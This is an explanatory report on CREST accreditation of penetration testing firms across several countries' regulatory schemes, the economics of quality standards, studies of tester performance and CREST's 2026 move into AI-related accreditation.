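Both outside companies need CBEST accreditation as well as CREST membership. Unlike ordinary CREST members, they must also employ people with CREST certificates. The intelligence company needs a CREST Certified Threat Intelligence Manager. The testing company needs a Certified Simulated Attack Manager, who can run such a test safely, and a Certified Simulated Attack Specialist, who has advanced attack skills. These people sign off all the main work. CREST developed the two attack exams with the regulators, who have assessed all three exams.

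Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming* adds that the attack manager and the specialist each need 14,000 hours of penetration testing experience (about eight years of full-time work), including 4,000 hours (more than two years) at financial institutions. The rule keeps novices away from live banking systems, but it also favours testing firms that already have banks as clients, because new firms will struggle to give their staff the required experience.

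The regulators reviewed CREST's process for accrediting companies and its codes of conduct, then added requirements for finance. CREST had helped to write the original standards, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*. It is less clear who now decides whether a firm is accredited, which matters to any firm that wants to challenge a rejection. The Bank of England says in one passage that it runs the accreditation process itself, and in another calls CREST the accreditation body.

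Complaints go to a body with some power over the accused. A bank that suspects its testers of manipulating the results must report them to CREST, and testers who suspect the bank, perhaps of warning its security staff or pressing for a more favourable report, must tell the regulator.

Smaller institutions can use STAR-FS, a version of CBEST that they run themselves. Under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024), CREST accredits the suppliers, and the regulator receives a summary and the repair plan. The test can count towards supervision if the regulator knew about it beforehand and could comment on its scope. Testers who suspect manipulation report it to CREST, which has no authority over their client and can only pass the matter on. The client can add caveats to the reports before the regulator sees them.

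The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* requires testers to state, for each scenario, whether the client helped them, for example by giving them access to its internal network. A reader can then tell a break-in from an attack that started inside.

Firms effectively need CREST membership to do CBEST or STAR-FS work. The requirement comes from the regulators' rules for these tests, not from a law about who may sell penetration testing, so a bank can hire anyone for its other tests.

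CREST also has dealings with schemes run by the UK's telecoms and aviation regulators. CREST's *The Bulletin* (2021) includes both in a list of 32 entries, alongside CBEST, the central bank of Pakistan and the World Bank. CREST describes the list only as bodies it had been "engaging with". That phrase covers both a regulator that requires CREST membership and one that has only met CREST's staff, so being listed is not evidence of recognition.

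### Australia and New Zealand

In Australia and New Zealand, CREST began with local bodies rather than a regulator's test. A working group formed in late 2010 out of the New Zealand Internet Task Force, a group of security specialists. Most of the working group's members represented buyers of testing, including the Bank of New Zealand and Kiwibank. Paul McKitrick, who chaired the task force, told iTnews that starting with buyers would prevent accusations that the group had colluded with testing firms to set the bar too high for others. The group also considered ways to stop large Australian firms from taking over New Zealand's smaller market.

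Australia's body had more money. CERT Australia, the government's centre for sharing information about cyber threats, agreed to back it, and the body's founders registered CREST Australia as a company on 15 February 2012. iTnews' *Feds back new security standards body* reports that the government gave a single grant of A$150,000. Alastair MacGibbon, a former head of the federal police's high-tech crime centre, became part-time chief executive. The Register's *Oz pen testers to get CREST creds* (2012) reported in March that CERT Australia would also send staff to CREST's sub-committees. This official support did not oblige anyone to hire a CREST tester. iTnews' *CREST Australia kicks off penetration testing exams* announced the first exams for the end of September.

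New Zealand's privacy regulator only recommended CREST certification. In a post on its website, *This kind of pen tester doesn't test pens*, Sanson (2014) advised anyone hiring testers to ask for it, but accepted that a tester without it might do a good job.

The formal relationship between the British CREST and its Australian and New Zealand counterpart, CREST ANZ, ended in April 2019. According to CREST, CREST ANZ has not adopted its accreditation standards and has no rights to its certificates, so membership of CREST ANZ alone is not equivalent to CREST membership. The British body, now CREST International, opened an Australian chapter that September. Technology Decisions' *CREST offers new cybersecurity qualifications in Australia* (2019) presented the move as part of an effort to make CREST's accreditations more consistent worldwide. According to *CREST International launches suite of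 technical cyber security qualifications and accreditations* (Jacob, 2019), the exams available locally had until then covered only penetration testing, while CREST International also examined people in incident response and threat intelligence. That gap may have been one reason for the split.

CREST ANZ kept its name and continued to accept members. Mitchell (2026), in *Liverton Security wins CREST ANZ member company status*, reports that a Wellington company joined in August 2026 after a review of its skills, methods and governance. One of the company's managers called it one of only a few suppliers with that status. By contrast, CREST International had more than 40 members operating in Australia, according to CREST's *Response to the 2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Discussion Paper*. Both bodies use the name CREST, so an Australian tender that asks for a "CREST member" without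 naming the body could attract a member of either one. CREST International adds to the confusion by stating that the Australian government has trusted it since 2012, although the local body ran the scheme for part of that time.

### Singapore

Singapore also began with a partnership, a memorandum of intent that its Cyber Security Agency signed with CREST and a local professional association in October 2015. The agency's *CSA Inks Partnerships with Local and Foreign Industry Players* described CREST's certificates as a competency baseline for testers and the firms that employ them. A CREST chapter and an exam centre opened on 28 July 2016, with the financial regulator and the banks' association among the agency's collaborators. QA Financial's *CREST opens Singapore branch* called the chapter CREST's first in Asia. The project ended in March 2021, and the professional association's president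 told CREST that uptake of the certificates and accreditations, which were voluntary, had been healthy.

A year later Singapore began requiring licences for two services, penetration testing and monitoring a client's systems for attacks. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Licensing framework for cybersecurity service providers under the Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2022), a law firm's note, says the requirement began on 11 April 2022, when Part 5 of the Act took effect. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) gives the fee as S$500 for an individual and S$1,000 for a business, and existing providers had until October to apply. Computer Weekly reports that a licence lasts two years and that selling these services without one can bring a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

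According to GoBusiness' *Penetration Testing Service Licence*, companies, freelancers, resellers, and subcontractors who test on behalf of another provider all need the licence. A CREST credential does not replace it.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) says the law should, over time, address the "information asymmetry" between consumers and providers, the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. Licensing can do this only if the licensing office checks quality, and its checks seem light, since a business pays only S$500 a year, a small fraction of CREST's cheapest subscription. The licence probably does more to keep out dishonest sellers and make the rest traceable than to separate good testers from mediocre ones.

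### Hong Kong and the United States

In Hong Kong, CREST partnered with the bankers' institute and ASTRI, a research body, but the partnership itself did not oblige banks to hire CREST members. Glover, CREST's president at the time, said in Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *CREST partners with HKIB and ASTRI in Hong Kong* that CREST's certificates had become the de facto standard in the UK and Australia. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority runs its own threat-led scheme, iCAST, which CREST includes in its list of 32.

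CREST has gained members in the United States, but there is little sign that it has official standing there. Its 2021 list includes the defence and homeland security departments, but again only as bodies it was engaging with. In *TrustedSec Achieves CREST Certification*, Kennedy (2025) announced that his American testing firm had joined and presented this as proof of high standards. Firms like his seem to join to impress clients, not because a regulator requires it.

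Elsewhere, governments have paid CREST to build up the industry. With money from Australia's foreign affairs department, CREST has mentored companies in Vietnam and Indonesia and run training in Thailand.

### The European Union's criteria

The EU set its conditions for testers in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which regulates how financial institutions handle computer failures and attacks. Under DORA's technical standards for threat-led tests, such a test mimics a real attack on an institution's critical live systems (European Union, 2025).

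*Choosing a DORA TLPT provider* explains that Article 27 of DORA requires testers to have specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red team testing (imitating a real attacker). Testers must also be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. The law does not name CREST or any other body.

The choice between certification and a code matters to CREST because, since the UK left the EU, an approval from its British office would probably not count as certification in a member state. CREST members could still qualify through the code of conduct they sign. A firm that follows another body's code could also qualify, even if nobody enforces that code.

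The European Central Bank's earlier framework, TIBER-EU, has more detailed requirements. According to *Threat intelligence providers*, every test needs an intelligence team with its own manager, and the authorities recognise a test only if its providers meet the framework's conditions. A bank that hires an unsuitable firm might therefore have to pay for another test.

### Recognition, licensing and criteria in law

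| | Recognised accreditor (CBEST) | State licence (Singapore) | Criteria in law (DORA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms that want CBEST work | Anyone selling penetration tests in Singapore | Firms that want to carry out DORA's threat-led tests |
| Who judges the firm | CREST and the Bank of England | A government licensing office | Mainly the institution that hires it |
| Role of CREST | Membership compulsory | No substitute for a licence | One possible source of a code of conduct |
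| Main sanction | Loss of CBEST work | Fine or prison | Loss of DORA work |

Recognising CREST is cheap for a regulator. The Bank of England did not have to hire examiners, build practice networks or set up a complaints office, because CREST already had them. The Bank could still add stricter rules for finance. Testing firms bear part of the cost, because they must pay whatever CREST charges or give up the work. Akerlof's warning about private institutions that vouch for quality applies here, since CREST has no competitor for CBEST. The regulator is also exposed to CREST's mistakes. If the leaked notes had been current, doubts about CREST's exams could have spread to CBEST.

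A state licence covers small buyers as well as banks, and the threat of prison is a much stronger deterrent than losing accreditation. But the standard has to be low enough for nearly every honest provider to pass, or the state would close down useful businesses. The UK government heard this objection in its 2022 consultation and decided not to regulate. Buyers may also mistake a licence for a sign of quality, when it shows only that a firm is legally allowed to operate.

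Setting criteria in law avoids giving any accreditor a monopoly and lets good firms without accreditation compete. But under DORA it is mostly the buyer who decides whether a tester has "specific expertise", and in an ordinary market for tests the buyer is the party least able to judge. Large banks employ specialists who can do it, and their regulators monitor them. Smaller institutions may simply look for a familiar accreditation, which would give CREST a role even though the law doesn't name it.

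Recognition suits a small number of dangerous, closely supervised tests, such as those under CBEST, because the regulator sees each one and can notice if accreditation is no longer a good sign of competence. It would work poorly for the whole market, because the regulator would see few of the tests that accredited firms carried out.

### Which certificates count

Australia's financial regulators chose a middle course with their threat-led scheme, CORIE, which dates from December 2020. The Council of Financial Regulators' *Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises (CORIE) Framework* (2022) sets out the qualifications and experience that individual testers should have, and lists acceptable certificates from several bodies, rather than relying on company accreditation. It leaves the choice of testing firm to each institution.

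The person leading the attack needs seven years' experience and two qualifications. The first is either CREST's Simulated Attack Manager certificate or a specified training course from the SANS Institute. The second can come from CREST, GIAC (the certification body linked to SANS) or OffSec, the company behind the OSCP. A leader could therefore qualify without sitting a CREST exam. The council does not explain how it decided that these qualifications were equivalent.

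The OSCP ranks lower and appears only in the recommendation for the most junior role. For that role, the council recommends the OSCP or a harder OffSec certificate, together with either CREST's Certified infrastructure certificate or a GIAC one. A junior tester with CREST's most advanced infrastructure certificate would therefore still need an OffSec one to match the recommendation. CHECK did not accept CREST's conversion route for OSCP holders. Because these bodies differ on which certificates are equivalent, a tester who works in both countries may have to pay for several exams in much the same skills.

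A list like Australia's also protects a regulator if one exam body has to stop holding exams. CREST's UK practical exams closed during the Covid-19 pandemic and, according to CREST, reopened on 15 June 2021 at Heathrow, Cheltenham and Milton Keynes. Until then, a firm whose only certified specialist left during the closure could not have put a colleague through the exam in the UK. In-person exams also meant long journeys for foreign candidates until the Certified practical moved to test centres, unless CREST opened a centre nearby, as it did in Singapore.

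The cost of preparing for the exam is harder to reduce. Adam Boileau, a New Zealand tester who helped to bring CREST there, failed the Certified exam. He told iTnews in 2012 that its technical level was not that high, but that it tested people's ability to work quickly and, for half the exam, without the internet. He thought candidates might need two or three weeks to prepare. At £1,100 a day, that would cost a firm £11,000 to £16,500 in lost income, far more than the exam fee. A foreign firm would bear this cost even though its clients might not have heard of the certificate.

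### One standard everywhere?

In 2012 the Australian and New Zealand founders wanted to keep to the British model where possible but expected to adapt exams, audits and fees to local law. Buyers might not have noticed the resulting differences. Sanson told New Zealanders in 2014 that a CREST-certified person had to lead any CREST-certified audit. CREST International's present rules for accrediting firms do not require this, so the CREST name has meant different things at different times and in different countries.

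Since the split, CREST has had more control over consistency because its own managers set the rules in every region. Its largely paper-based assessment is fairly easy to apply the same way in London and Jakarta, but firms in different countries are also most likely to look the same on paper.

CREST has started to design tests as well as accredit testers. *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services* (Healy, 2026) introduces a framework that financial supervisors in any country can use. It has much in common with the Bank of England's schemes, including their four-phase structure, and calls for at least two attack scenarios. Adopting it would save a small central bank years of work. The framework relies from the start on CREST-accredited companies and certified individuals. The Bank of England reviewed CREST's standards and added its own, but a supervisor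 that adopts the framework unchanged would leave that review to CREST.

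## Whether accreditation raised the quality of testing

The Bank of England's rule that only CREST members may carry out CBEST tests makes most sense if accredited firms test better than others. They may well, but there is little evidence. The main study of British penetration testing relied on interviews, and more than half of the testers interviewed worked for CREST member firms. The closest thing to a direct experiment looked at automated scans rather than penetration tests.

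### Four parts of quality

Researchers could measure at least four aspects of a firm's quality. The most obvious is the share of flaws it finds. A team that reports 12 of the 20 flaws within the agreed scope has found 60%. Nobody knows the total on a client's live system, so researchers plant known flaws, called seeded flaws, in a test system.

Agreement between testers shows how much the result depends on which team the client hired. If two teams test the same system and report 14 different flaws in total, 8 of them in both reports, they agree on 57%. Accuracy includes the share of reported flaws that really exist and whether the severity ratings and recommended fixes are right. Safe conduct means keeping to the scope, breaking nothing, cleaning up afterwards and protecting the client's data.

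A firm can do well on one of these and badly on another. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that carry out penetration tests, reports that some set-ups found more real flaws, while others raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws. The same could happen with human testers. A team that copies every scanner alert into its report will find more of the flaws but waste more of the client's time on false alarms.

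A single combined score hides differences between testers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university's computer science network. They scored each valid finding for its severity and for the technical skill it required, then added the two. Two of the professionals each made 13 valid findings. One scored 44 for severity and 67.4 for skill, and the other scored 64 and 21.8. The first came top overall and the second came fourth, but a client who mainly wanted dangerous vulnerabilities fixed would have preferred the second. An accreditor that gave each firm a single mark would also have to decide how much weight to give severity and skill.

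### What a minimum standard does to a market

The economist Hayne Leland took up Akerlof's problem in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979). He showed that quality tends to fall wherever sellers know more about it than buyers do, and that a minimum standard would help in some markets, though it is not generally the ideal solution. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, but it can also raise prices and leave some buyers with nothing they can afford.

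An extension of the invented market from the first section shows both effects. Suppose firms can sell three services:

- a scan, which costs £1,000 to carry out and is worth £2,000 to the client
- a short test, which costs £4,000 and is worth £5,500
- a careful test, which costs £8,000 and is worth £10,000

Clients can't tell these apart, so every firm sells the cheapest service the rules allow, and competition pushes the price down to cost. Four of the ten clients can spend no more than £5,000. The last column adds up each client's gain, which is the value of the service minus its price.

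| Rule | What clients buy | Price | Clients served | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scans | £1,000 | 10 | £10,000 |
| Scans banned | Short tests | £4,000 | 10 | £15,000 |
| Only careful tests allowed | Careful tests | £8,000 | 6 | £12,000 |
| Voluntary badge for careful tests | 6 careful tests, 4 scans | £8,000 or £1,000 | 10 | £16,000 |

Banning scans quadruples the price but leaves clients better off. Banning short tests as well doubles the price again, and four clients go without any test. The voluntary badge does best because the six richer clients can identify a careful test and the other four can still buy something. This fits the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of Leland's article, according to which certification would probably serve society better than licensing, even where licensing helps.

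Unlike the badge in the table, CREST accreditation does not guarantee a careful test. If the six clients paid £8,000 each for badged tests and received only scans, each would lose £6,000, and the ten clients together would be £32,000 worse off than if they had bought nothing. A badge that clients trust but nobody checks can therefore do more harm than no badge. In *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality*, Panzar and Savage (2011) studied a market in which unexpected costs lead some firms to cheat on their reputation for high quality. A testing firm could be in that position if its best tester resigned halfway through a busy year.

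Leland also argued that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. Established firms gain when a high standard keeps out cheaper rivals, just as careful firms would gain from a ban on short tests. The usual worry about CREST is the opposite, that member firms will want an easy standard. Both could be right, because members gain from a hard entrance test and from light checks after they join. CREST's renewal is lighter than its first assessment, which fits this pattern, but a light renewal also costs less to run, which could explain it too.

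Michael Metzger revisited Leland's model in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He agreed that markets with hidden quality tend to produce lemons, but found that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society, depending on factors such as the cost of good work. According to the blog's summary, the case for a standard is stronger when quality is cheap. Good penetration testing is expensive because it takes days of skilled people's time.

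It is unclear whether CREST and CHECK have raised prices. CREST's fees alone add little to an established firm's costs. A large rise would have to come from firms having fewer competitors, or from their spending more days on each job, which clients might welcome.

### What testers and clients reported

The best evidence on the two schemes comes from interviews that Knowles, Baron and McGarr conducted in a joint project of Lancaster University and the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body. They spoke to 54 people in 46 sessions. Thirty-two worked for 22 testing firms, and 15, including five from local government, worked for 12 client organisations. Nine represented bodies that run or oversee schemes, including CESG and CREST. Two people are counted twice because they represented both a testing firm and one of these bodies.

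Knowles and colleagues report that most interviewees thought CREST, CHECK and similar schemes had done much to make firms more professional and better prepared to deliver tests. The most concrete evidence is that firms often said they had adopted formal management standards, mainly ISO 27001 and, for quality management, ISO 9001, to get CREST or CHECK approval. But these standards govern how a firm is run, and a firm that stores its clients' data safely can still miss most of the flaws in their systems.

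Testers also described safer conduct. According to one account, testers five to ten years earlier had often launched exploits in bulk without matching them to the target's operating system or knowing everything the code did. By the time of the interviews, those who still used exploits generally chose ones they were sure about and asked the client first. CREST was founded during that period, so accreditation may have contributed, but clients' dislike of exploitation may have mattered just as much. Firms were less careful about checking permission. When a test involved a system owned by a third party, most preferred to have the client sign a statement that it had the authority to allow the test. One firm explained that it was "too time-consuming to check it all".

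Scoping remained a weak point. Some clients complained that firms scoped tests by questionnaire and rarely met them. Several public-sector clients of CHECK said that others like them deliberately narrowed the scope so the test would find less, because they feared the consequences of a bad result. Two CHECK firms had heard the same. Suppose a council's systems have 20 flaws and the council keeps 8 of them out of scope. A team that finds 9 of the remaining 12 has found 75% of the flaws it was allowed to look for, but only 45% of those an attacker could use. Accrediting the testers doesn't bring the other 8 into scope. At the time, the government's guidance on scoping these tests was four pages long, and only two of those pages had any content.

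Among eight clients at eight organisations, opinions of the reports they received ranged from "very impressed" to "atrocious". Small clients were the happiest, while larger ones, which usually had more technical staff, noticed more variation. The most likely explanation is that the larger clients were better able to recognise a poor report. If so, satisfaction surveys would overrate firms that sell to small clients, and an accreditor that relied on complaints would receive the fewest from the clients who most need protection.

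Some firms left out material that clients wanted. Only nine interviewees, from seven testing firms, said their reports included proofs of concept, such as a command the client can run to see the flaw and later check that the fix worked. Most firms offered to retest, usually for an extra fee. One interviewee called leaving out proofs of concept a "business decision". Seven people, from six firms, said they analysed root causes, for example by explaining that 40 machines lacked updates because nobody was responsible for installing them.

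The study does not report which of these firms were accredited, but 13 of the 22 testing firms belonged to CREST. Only seven firms in the whole sample mentioned providing proofs of concept, so at least six CREST members did not. By the same reasoning, at least seven CREST members did not mention analysing root causes. This suggests that CREST accreditation did not ensure that clients got either.

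CHECK supervised firms more closely than CREST did, but it is unclear whether this improved testing. According to Knowles and colleagues, CESG reviewed CHECK reports and asked every firm each year for the two pieces of work that best showed its technical ability. One client still complained that CHECK reports rarely analysed root causes. CREST did not audit reports, and two interviewees, one of them from a CREST member, thought it should.

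### How much weight the interviews can bear

Of the 32 interviewees from testing firms, 18 worked for CREST members and 10 for CHECK firms, with an unknown overlap. Those at accredited firms had reason to speak well of the schemes, because their firms used accreditation to win work, but they also knew best what had changed when their firms applied. The researchers could have compared the opinions of the 18 interviewees from CREST members with those of the other 14, but they published no such comparison.

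Interviewees were also poor judges of their own work. Testing firms were satisfied with their own reports but mostly disapproved of other firms' reports. They could not all have been right, since any poor report presumably satisfied the firm that wrote it.

BSI had an interest too, since it publishes and sells standards and the study recommended new ones. That gave it a reason to find gaps in the existing schemes, so its praise for them is more credible than CREST's would be. But BSI also needed the goodwill of CESG and CREST, because a workshop it hosted in July 2015 concluded that a national standard could go ahead only with their explicit support.

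The most believable statements went against the speaker's interest. The CREST member who wanted CREST to audit reports was asking for more scrutiny of its own work. The public-sector clients who described narrowed scopes were criticising organisations like their own.

Even unbiased interviewees could not have settled the question, because neither clients nor testers usually learn which flaws a test missed. The interviews are therefore useful evidence about reporting, scoping and some kinds of conduct, but provide almost no evidence about the share of flaws found. Knowles and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they had found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing was in practice.

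Later research has filled only part of the gap. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) still reports few empirical studies of how testers work and make decisions, and relies partly on one author's 13 years as a tester. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), another interview study, asked testers how they control quality. They mentioned checklists, baseline scans with automated tools, and working in teams. One said that testing web applications becomes monotonous and that motivation fades after three or four days. An accreditor could check for teamwork and baseline scans more easily than it could judge skill, but the study did not measure whether either helps testers find more flaws.

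### Buying scans for a site with planted flaws

The payment card industry provides a more direct test of approved suppliers, the companies that have passed its security council's trial and sell the compulsory quarterly scans. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) bought these scans for a website they had deliberately made insecure.

The researchers built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. The council's rules required a business to fix 26 of those 29 before it could pass. The shop looked like it could take orders, but its payment system was a dummy. The researchers signed up like ordinary customers, so the vendors had no reason to make a special effort. They completed the experiment with six scanning services, four approved by the council and two not. After each scan they fixed only what the vendor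 insisted on, then ordered another, until the site passed.

| Scanning service | Approved? | Advertised price | Flaws found, of 29 | Found but let pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 0 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 3 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 4 |

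On average, the three approved scanning systems found 62% of the flaws and the two unapproved ones found 40%. But one unapproved service found as many as the weakest approved one, and the sample was too small for Rahaman and colleagues to conclude that approval made a difference. Price was also a poor guide, since Scanner 1 cost six times as much as Scanner 4 and used the same technology.

The last column of the table shows a different kind of failure. All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic fail, but only Scanners 2 and 5 made the researchers fix it. The other four passed the site anyway. The experiment can't show why, but a business that buys a scan in order to pass has little reason to return to a vendor that fails it. A trial on the council's own system tests whether a vendor can find flaws, but it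 doesn't test whether the vendor will fail a paying customer.

Even the best service certified a shop with seven flaws that the rules required the owner to fix. Two of them were login forms open to SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into the form. Of the eight flaws planted in the web application itself, Scanner 2 found two and the other services found none. Scanner 2 also reported a nonexistent SQL injection flaw because the shop's currency selector repeated the scanner's test input back to it. The researchers had to change this harmless feature to get the certificate.

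Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 gentle checks on 1,203 real websites that accepted card payments. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have stopped them passing. This is weaker evidence against the vendors, because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan. They acknowledged that banks might also have failed to examine the results.

The experiment applies only partly to penetration testing. Every scan ran automatically, so the results don't measure how many flaws a skilled person finds. The scanners did worst on web application flaws, where a human tester should add most, because a person can understand what a login form is for and try to misuse it. The results are also from 2019, and scanners may have improved since then.

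The gap between finding a flaw and acting on it probably also exists in penetration testing. A testing firm can please a client by rating a serious weakness as minor, unless a rule like CHECK's requires it to justify the rating.

The study's method is the part that best applies to penetration testing. An accreditor, or a group of large buyers, could set up a fictitious company with seeded flaws and hire firms to test it without telling them it was fake. The company would need to be more convincing than a fake online shop, because testers discuss the scope with the client. Some scanning vendors' contracts banned customers from publishing any comparison of results, which is why Rahaman and colleagues left out the vendors' names. CREST could avoid this problem by requiring members to consent to anonymous test purchases.

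### Whether testers find the same flaws

Lin and colleagues asked the ten professionals in their experiment to work for at least ten hours each on a network of about 8,000 machines. Together the professionals found 49 different valid flaws. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The most successful testers found 13 each, or 27% of the total, and the least successful found 3.

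The testers' findings were much more accurate than they were consistent from one tester to another. The published percentages imply that 69 of their 71 submissions were valid. Each tester found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system or administrator access to it. A client who hired any one of the ten would have received an accurate report of serious problems that omitted most of the known flaws.

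The size of the network explains part of this. Ten hours for 8,000 machines is under five seconds a machine, so testers had to choose where to look, and they chose differently. Two teams that spent a week on one small application would probably agree more. Still, a missed flaw is weak evidence of incompetence. If a client complained to CREST that a second firm had found a flaw the first missed, the first firm could truthfully reply that competent testers often differ. Ten people are too few to show whether certified testers did better than others.

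### Counting against a known total

Nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains, but one could try to estimate the total from two independent tests, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose an accreditor plants 20 flaws and sends in two teams without telling them the total. Team A finds 12, team B finds 10, and 8 of the flaws appear in both reports. Team B found 8 of team A's 12 flaws, or two-thirds. If team B also found two-thirds of all the flaws, its 10 finds imply a total of 15. The general formula multiplies the two teams' finds and divides by the number they share:

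12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The true total is 20, so the estimate is five too low. The formula assumes that team B was just as likely to find a flaw that team A missed as one that team A found. But team B found 8 of the 12 flaws that team A found and only 2 of the 8 that team A missed. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, which then appear in neither report.

This can happen even when the teams work separately and are equally good. Suppose 10 of the 20 flaws are easy, with each team having an 85% chance of finding each one, and the other 10 are hard, with a 25% chance each. On average, each team will find 11 flaws, and about 7.9 will be found by both. The formula then gives about 15 again. If both teams use the same scanner, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will fall further. Teams with different specialities can make the estimate too high. If the teams still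 found 12 and 10 flaws but shared only 4, the estimate would be 30.

Two tests of a real system usually underestimate the total number of flaws, and the error is largest where hidden flaws matter most. A client could easily conclude that its two testers had found nearly everything. With planted flaws, the accreditor knows the total and can calculate, for example, that team A found 60% and team B 50%. But people plant the flaws they know how to plant, so a team might do well on those and still miss an unusual combination of small mistakes in a real system.

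### How many tests a fair comparison needs

One test per team can't show that team A is better. Two extra flaws out of 20 could easily be luck. Suppose accredited firms really do find 60% of flaws and other firms 50%. Researchers usually plan an experiment so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting one if none exists. Statisticians' standard values for those two requirements are 0.84 and 1.96. The number of flaw-attempts needed on each side, where one flaw-attempt is one team's chance to find one seeded flaw, is then:

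(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

With 20 flaws in each test, comparing accredited firms with others would take 20 tests from each group, each by a different firm. This assumes that every attempt to find a flaw is independent, which is unrealistic. A strong team will find many of its 20 flaws and a tired one will miss many, so 20 results from one team carry less information than 20 results from 20 teams. The similarity of results within a test is measured by a correlation, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The required number of attempts is multiplied by 1 + 19 × the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9 and each group needs 56 tests.

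The table gives the cost if each test takes five days at £1,100 a day.

| Correlation within a test | Tests on each side | Cost of both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | £220,000 |
| 0.1 | 56 | £616,000 |
| 0.3 | 129 | £1,419,000 |

Planting more flaws in each test only slightly reduces the number of tests needed. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the flaws from 20 to 40 cuts the requirement from 56 tests to 48, and no number of flaws would bring it below 39. The researchers therefore need more firms. Three approved scanning systems and two unapproved ones were too few to settle whether approval worked.

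The £616,000 experiment would be expensive for a university but not for the industry. It would take about a sixth of CREST's annual subscription income if every member paid only the cheapest rate. CREST would have to accept the risk of finding no difference, and would be wise to let someone else run the experiment and publish the result either way.

### Separating accreditation from selection

Even if accredited firms clearly tested better than others, that would not show that accreditation had improved them. Good firms may be more likely to apply, and firms that can afford the fees may also be able to afford better testers. This does not matter to a buyer who only wants to pick a good firm, but it matters to a regulator, because if accreditation only identifies good firms, making it compulsory will not improve weak ones.

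A better experiment would test the same firms before and after accreditation. CREST's Pathway stages make this possible, because firms join them before they are ready for accreditation. Researchers could have each firm test one system on entry and a different one after CREST accredits it. They would also need to test firms that never applied, because the whole industry may improve over the same years. Firms that CREST narrowly rejects would also be a useful comparison, because they probably resemble those that narrowly pass.

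Comparing certified testers with uncertified ones is cheaper but less reliable, because a certificate may overstate its holder's skill, as the leak of CREST's exam notes suggested. NCSC's collection of CHECK reports could show whether a firm's reporting improves the longer it belongs to the scheme, but not which flaws its testers missed.

Showing whether accreditation made testing safer would need different evidence, because accidents are rare. A firm that has done 100 tests without causing an outage could still have a true outage rate as high as 3%. If accreditation cut the rate from 2% to 1%, an experiment would need about 2,300 tests in each group to detect the improvement reliably, which no researcher could afford. NCSC or CREST could collect the figures at little cost by requiring member firms to report how many tests they carry out and every outage they cause. Some firms would under-report,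 but an accreditor could check a sample of the returns with clients, who notice outages.

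## How CREST accredits firms that use AI or test AI systems

In 2026, CREST extended accreditation to artificial intelligence, although there was little evidence that accreditation had improved ordinary penetration testing. In July it began to assess how firms use AI tools in their own tests, and in August it began to assess whether firms can test a client's AI system, such as a chatbot. These abilities are separate, so a firm that is expert at breaking into chatbots might use AI only to tidy up its reports.

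### How many testers use AI

In its announcements, CREST relies on its survey of 62 cybersecurity providers in 19 countries. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports that 69% used AI in penetration testing, 76% had increased their use over the past year and 85% expected clients to ask about it.

The first two figures can't both describe AI use in penetration testing across the whole sample, because 43 firms would then use it and 47 would have increased their use. The 76% may include AI in other parts of the business, or it may apply only to the 43 users, in which case about 33 firms, just over half the sample, had increased their use.

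Jones does not explain how CREST chose the 62, and firms interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The survey shows that AI is common in the trade, but it does not reliably measure how many firms use it.

Firms used AI most for writing reports (47%) and for scanning networks and listing what is on them (44%), according to Compare the Cloud's *CREST AI Charter signs up 60 cybersecurity firms across 17 countries*. Jones adds that they preferred general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini to specialist testing platforms. This creates a risk for clients, because a tester who pastes a draft report into a public chatbot gives another company a description of how to break into the client's systems.

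AI will probably not make tests much cheaper for clients. Some firms told CREST that they had cut preparation and reporting from weeks to days, but they also had to pay for developers and for checking the AI's output. Many said they used the time saved to investigate more deeply, which a client would find hard to verify.

### From principles to requirements

In February 2026, experts from CREST and its member firms met in Abu Dhabi and proposed nine principles for using AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* explains them. Under the principles, firms should tell clients when they use AI, keep records of its use, and have qualified people who can step in and overrule it. They should also say whether they will use client data to train models, manage the risks of outside suppliers, and plan for the AI failing during a job.

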